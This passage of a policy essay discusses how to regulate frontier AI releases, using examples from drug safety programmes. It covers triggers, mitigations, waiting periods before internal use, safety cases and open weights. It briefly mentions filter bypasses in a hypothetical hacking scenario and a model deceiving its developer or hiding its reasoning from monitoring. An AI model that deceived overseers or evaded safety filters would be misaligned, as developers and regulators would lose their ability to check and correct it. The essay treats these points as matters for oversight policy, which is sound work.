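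The formula assumes that harm accrues monthly and falls once the mitigation arrives, which isn't how a disaster works. If each unprotected month carried a 1% chance of a loss worth 1,000, expected harm would rise from 4 to 14 a month. This exceeds the benefit, so even a promise certain to be kept would not justify an early release. If the chance were 0.1%, expected harm would be only 5 a month, and early release could be justified again. Nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart for a frontier model, so for the worst harms the formula can identify the source of the disagreement but not resolve it.

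The formula also doesn't work for open weights. The developer cannot add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded, so p is close to zero for those copies, even if the promise is sincere. The harm can also continue long after the model would otherwise have gone out of use.

### Who has to wait?

Restricting a release can delay defenders more than skilled attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a restricted release in which skilled attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a foreign model. In the illustrative baseline, attackers find one after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. After one year of restriction, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so an immediate release would have added access for a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers.

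Unskilled attackers gain almost the full capability from a release because they have little chance of finding a substitute, so release is not necessarily the better policy. Commey compares controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

In the same model, a head start works only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need three months on average (an imaginary figure) and attackers take as long as in the baseline, a three-month head start succeeds 57% of the time and a six-month one 74%. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 81% of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute before defenders deployed their protection. Speeding up repairs would raise that limit.

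### What the rule should say

A requirement needs a trigger that determines when it applies. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose pairing two thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well the mitigations must then work. A regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts would then estimate which capabilities would make that harm likely, and how much protection would bring the risk back down. If the developer cannot provide that protection, it must stop development until it can.

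Most of this work does not need the finished model, so a developer can shorten the delay by doing it before training ends. The weak point is the experts' estimates, because AI has no record comparable to aviation's. American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and investigators have decades of flights and crashes to learn from.

The trigger for a requirement should measure the capability itself, with safeguards off. A trigger based only on computing power would cover some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones. The clozapine programme's standard blood-count cut-off similarly excluded people whose counts were naturally and harmlessly low.

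Each requirement should also name the harm it is meant to prevent. The thalidomide programme targeted birth defects, so everyone knew what would count as a failure. "Cyber risk" is too vague, since it could mean anything from a stolen password to a blackout.

The mitigation should be in force on the day the capability is released. Otherwise a developer may put it off once the model is earning money, as drug companies did with confirmatory trials once their drugs were on sale. ARI, an American advocacy group, cites an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached the company's High level for hacking, without some of the safeguards that critics thought the company's framework required.

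Before the release, the regulator and the developer need to agree on how to measure success and on what result will force a change. The fentanyl programme never set a level of unsuitable prescriptions that would force a change. The requirement should also limit the burden on legitimate users, because the paperwork for clozapine kept some patients from a drug they needed.

Outsiders need data that the developer has not selected. Through Sentinel, the FDA sends queries to insurers and receives only totals. An AI regulator could do the same with developers, asking about blocked requests and closed accounts without reading everyone's conversations. It would also have to know which model the data came from. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system an auditor tested is the one they are using. A digital fingerprint of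 the weights, filed before testing, would help, but the filters around the model can change while the weights stay the same. Evaluators inside the company could check both the weights and the filters. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

The company should have a deadline for submitting the first assessment, and the regulator should have one for reviewing it. The FDA was slow to review the long-acting opioid programme, so the manufacturers repeated the same inadequate methods. For a model that people attack from the first day, a month is a sensible deadline for the first assessment, with perhaps two weeks for the regulator to reply.

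Penalties should increase in steps. The FDA had too few penalties between a minor fine and withdrawing a drug that patients needed. An AI regulator could restrict one capability, then impose fines that grow with revenue, then stop the company's next release, and withdraw the model only as a last resort. Following the rule should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports Amodei's argument that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care.

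The regulator needs the power to revise the mitigations quickly, because the changes to the isotretinoin programme took three years and a new way round a filter can spread in a day. If the regulator tightens a safeguard in an emergency, it should have to publish its reasons and allow an appeal afterwards.

Finally, each requirement should expire unless the regulator renews it. The clozapine programme remained an official requirement for more than three years after the FDA stopped enforcing much of it. Companies will lobby against renewal, so the regulator should base its decision on the measure of success that everyone agreed on at the start.

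### A hypothetical release

Suppose a developer is training a model that may be much better at hacking than its predecessor. Six months before release, the regulator and the developer agree on the following terms. The numbers are again imaginary.

| Part of the requirement | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | With safeguards off, the model builds working attacks for at least 10 of 40 recently discovered flaws |
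| Named harm | Someone uses the model to break into a system without the owner's permission |
| In force on day one | Filters on hacking requests, and identity checks for security professionals who need fewer blocks |
| Measure of success | Fewer than 1% of attack tasks get past the safeguards, and filters block no more than 5% of legitimate security work |
| Independent data | Outside assessors test the version on sale and run queries on the developer's logs |
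| First assessment | 30 days after release, with a reply from the regulator within 14 days |
| Penalties | Limits on hacking functions, then daily fines based on revenue, then withdrawal |
| Revision | The regulator can tighten the safeguards within 48 hours |
| Expiry | One year after release, unless the regulator renews the terms |

The finished model builds attacks for 14 of the 40 flaws, so the requirement applies. The assessors then try 300 attack tasks against the safeguards, and nine (3%) succeed. That is three times the limit, so the model cannot be released to the public yet. The developer gives access to vetted defenders, including companies that protect many small organisations, and starts retraining its filters.

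Five weeks later, the assessors try 300 new tasks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, by a rule of thumb that statisticians use for drug trials, so 300 is about the fewest tasks that could support a limit of 1%. The tasks have to be new because the developer might have trained its filters on the old ones. A five-week wait is worthwhile, given the imaginary values from the earlier example and a mitigation that removes 90% of the harm, unless the developer would have been at least 80% likely to keep a promise to fix the filters after release.

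The public release goes ahead. By the 30-day assessment, someone has published a trick that gets past the filters, and 12 of 300 attack tasks now succeed. The regulator limits the hacking functions to verified security professionals, while everyone else keeps access to the rest of the model. The developer blocks the trick in six days and pays no fine. The filters also block 8% of legitimate security work. The developer brings that below 5% by checking applicants faster, so more of them can work without the public filters.

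None of these figures measures how many break-ins the requirement prevented. The assessors ask companies that investigate cyberattacks, and learn of two attacks in which criminals probably used the model. That is far too few to compare with earlier months, so the regulator has to use the share of attacks that get through as a stand-in.

After ten months, an open-weight model becomes equally good at finding flaws, but not at building attacks. When the terms expire, the regulator drops the limits on finding flaws, which by then mainly inconvenience defenders, and renews the rest.

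### Harm before release

A requirement that takes effect at release comes too late if the model is stolen or does damage inside the company before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) therefore calls for earlier tests, forecasts of a model's capabilities before training, and better security throughout development.

In November 2026, annawang proposed a fixed wait before developers could use a model internally. A developer could keep training a version during its wait. If the rule blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The wait would apply to a whole family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, but weak models would be exempt. In an emergency, an auditor could allow early use of one named version, for example to counter a model that was already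 causing damage. Longer waits might become necessary because some problems, such as those that arise when many agents work together, take time to surface.

A minimum wait is easy to enforce, but it ends on the same day whether or not the tests found something alarming. It therefore works best when the model must also achieve a set result before the developer can use it.

Anthropic has adopted a narrower version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

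Estimates of the delay support part of that criticism. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate when AI would far surpass humans. In that model, a 14-day wait would delay that point by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would have a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This estimate also comes from the AI Futures Project, so the two are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

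People who mainly want to slow AI down therefore prefer longer waits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Testing needs much less time. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks under the European code of practice, and METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release. By that standard, Anthropic's 14 days are short even for testing.

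### Safety cases

A safety case is an alternative to a fixed list of requirements. The developer has to argue, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator sets a goal, and the developer chooses how to reach it and defends that choice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

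*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three forms the argument can take: the model lacks the ability to cause harm, it has the ability but controls prevent the harm, or it has the ability but developers can trust it not to cause harm. The hypothetical developer could have used the first argument if its model had failed at hacking. Because the model built 14 attacks, the developer would have to argue that its filters and account checks were good enough.

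This flexibility is useful for dangers that nobody knows how to measure, such as a model that deceives its developer, because a fixed list would probably include the wrong tests. But a persuasive document can conceal weak evidence. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues see a risk of it when AI developers write the argument only after finishing the model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that the tests at the end are only part of the evidence.

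Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone could yet make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements under commercial pressure, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Different auditors could also treat similar companies differently. Westover prefers limits on AI research itself, such as a ban on using models less than six months old in that research.

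These are good reasons not to make a safety case the only condition for release. A regulator can use fixed limits for dangers that have a test, such as hacking, and require a safety case for the rest. In each safety case, the developer should state in advance which results would prove its argument wrong. For example, if a developer argues that it can detect deception by reading a model's written reasoning, the argument should fail automatically once the model can reliably hide what it is doing.

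### What the delay costs

Delaying a model can mean losing large benefits, but a requirement rarely has to withhold all of them. In the example with T = 12, suppose that vetted users obtain 30% of the monthly benefit during the two-month wait and cause almost no harm. The loss from waiting then falls from 12 to 6. With a mitigation that removes 90% of the harm, waiting is better unless the promise is at least 81% likely to come true, up from 61%. The developer can also release the rest of the model and hold back only the hacking functions, provided its filters can separate the two.

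*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a public release can make AI more dangerous if the company keeps using the model internally. Anthropic staff had access to the first version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, while the public had to wait. During such a delay, the public has less chance to see what AI can do and prepare for it, and the company gains power over everyone else. The essay tentatively recommends delaying public releases only if developers also slow down development and internal use. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, which is the main purpose of restrictions on hacking. But its argument is a strong reason to apply some of the same tests before internal use. Otherwise, a developer whose model failed the tests for public release could still use it to build a more dangerous one.

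### Small companies, rivals and open weights

The same compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. An evaluation that cost $2 million would be 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, but 10% for one earning $20 million. Exempting small companies would remove this burden, but one of them could then build a dangerous model without having to evaluate it. A better answer is to charge developers according to revenue and use the money to pay for everyone's evaluations.

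Drug law suggests another answer, since makers of generic drugs can share the original company's safety programme. A regulator could similarly support shared filters and identity checks that small developers could use at a fair price. Developers would still have to report their results separately, because pooled data made it hard to tell which fentanyl product was causing the problems. Regulatory capture would remain a danger, because large companies would probably build the shared tools.

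Competitors that the rule doesn't cover are a harder problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. A national law removes much of that pressure between domestic companies. Foreign companies that sell access in the country would also have to follow it, but other foreign companies could continue as before.

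*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has a large enough lead over China to slow down, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of losing a national race but a poor one to the fear of misuse, since a criminal needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, which a less advanced country can supply. Pausing for mitigations is less valuable if such a model is already available, so the regulator should compare a new release with the alternatives. It should make that comparison itself, because developers have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their competitors' models are.

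Developers of open-weight models would find the requirement hardest to meet. If the hypothetical developer had planned to publish its weights, filters and account checks would not have counted. Assessors would have had to remove the safeguards and retrain the model on hacking material to see what an attacker could recover. The developer might have passed by removing enough of the capability, or by giving defenders time to repair the most serious flaws. If neither worked, the requirement would have effectively banned the developer from publishing that model's weights.

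That is a loss for researchers and small businesses that want to adapt a model, keep their data private or avoid depending on one supplier. Some safeguards also remain useful after publication, because casual users may not bother to remove them. But judging open-weight models by a weaker standard would let a developer avoid the requirement by publishing the weights, after which nobody can correct a mistake. A fairer concession is to apply the strict tests only above the trigger, which would exempt most open-weight models, and to raise the trigger when defenders have caught up.
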